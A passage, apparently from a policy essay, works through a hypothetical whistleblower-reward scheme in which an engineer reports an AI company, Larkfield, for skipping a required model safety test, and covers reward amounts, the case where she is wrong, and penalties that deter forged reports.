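In month five the office confirms the breach and pays Mara $3 million. In month 20 Larkfield pays $40 million for skipping the test and $20 million for the false response. Mara's share is 20% of the $60 million total, or $12 million, so she receives another $9 million. A colleague who came forward with the vice-president's message after the subpoena gets 5%, or $3 million. The office keeps the remaining $45 million to pay for staff and future rewards.

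Now suppose Mara is wrong, because Larkfield tested the finished model on a second group of computers that she couldn't see. Everything is the same until week seven, when Larkfield produces all eight logs. The billing records match them, and the office closes the case in week ten without publicly naming Larkfield. Larkfield has lost some staff time and perhaps $200,000 in legal fees. Mara receives no money, but firing her for the report would still be illegal because her mistake was reasonable.

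If she had forged the log instead, the billing records would expose the forgery. The office would demand the signed statement from her lawyer, learn her name and refer her to prosecutors. If such a lie had a 2% chance of earning the full $12 million, a penalty of about $245,000 would make it unprofitable under the earlier formula for deterring false reports, and many AI engineers could pay that.
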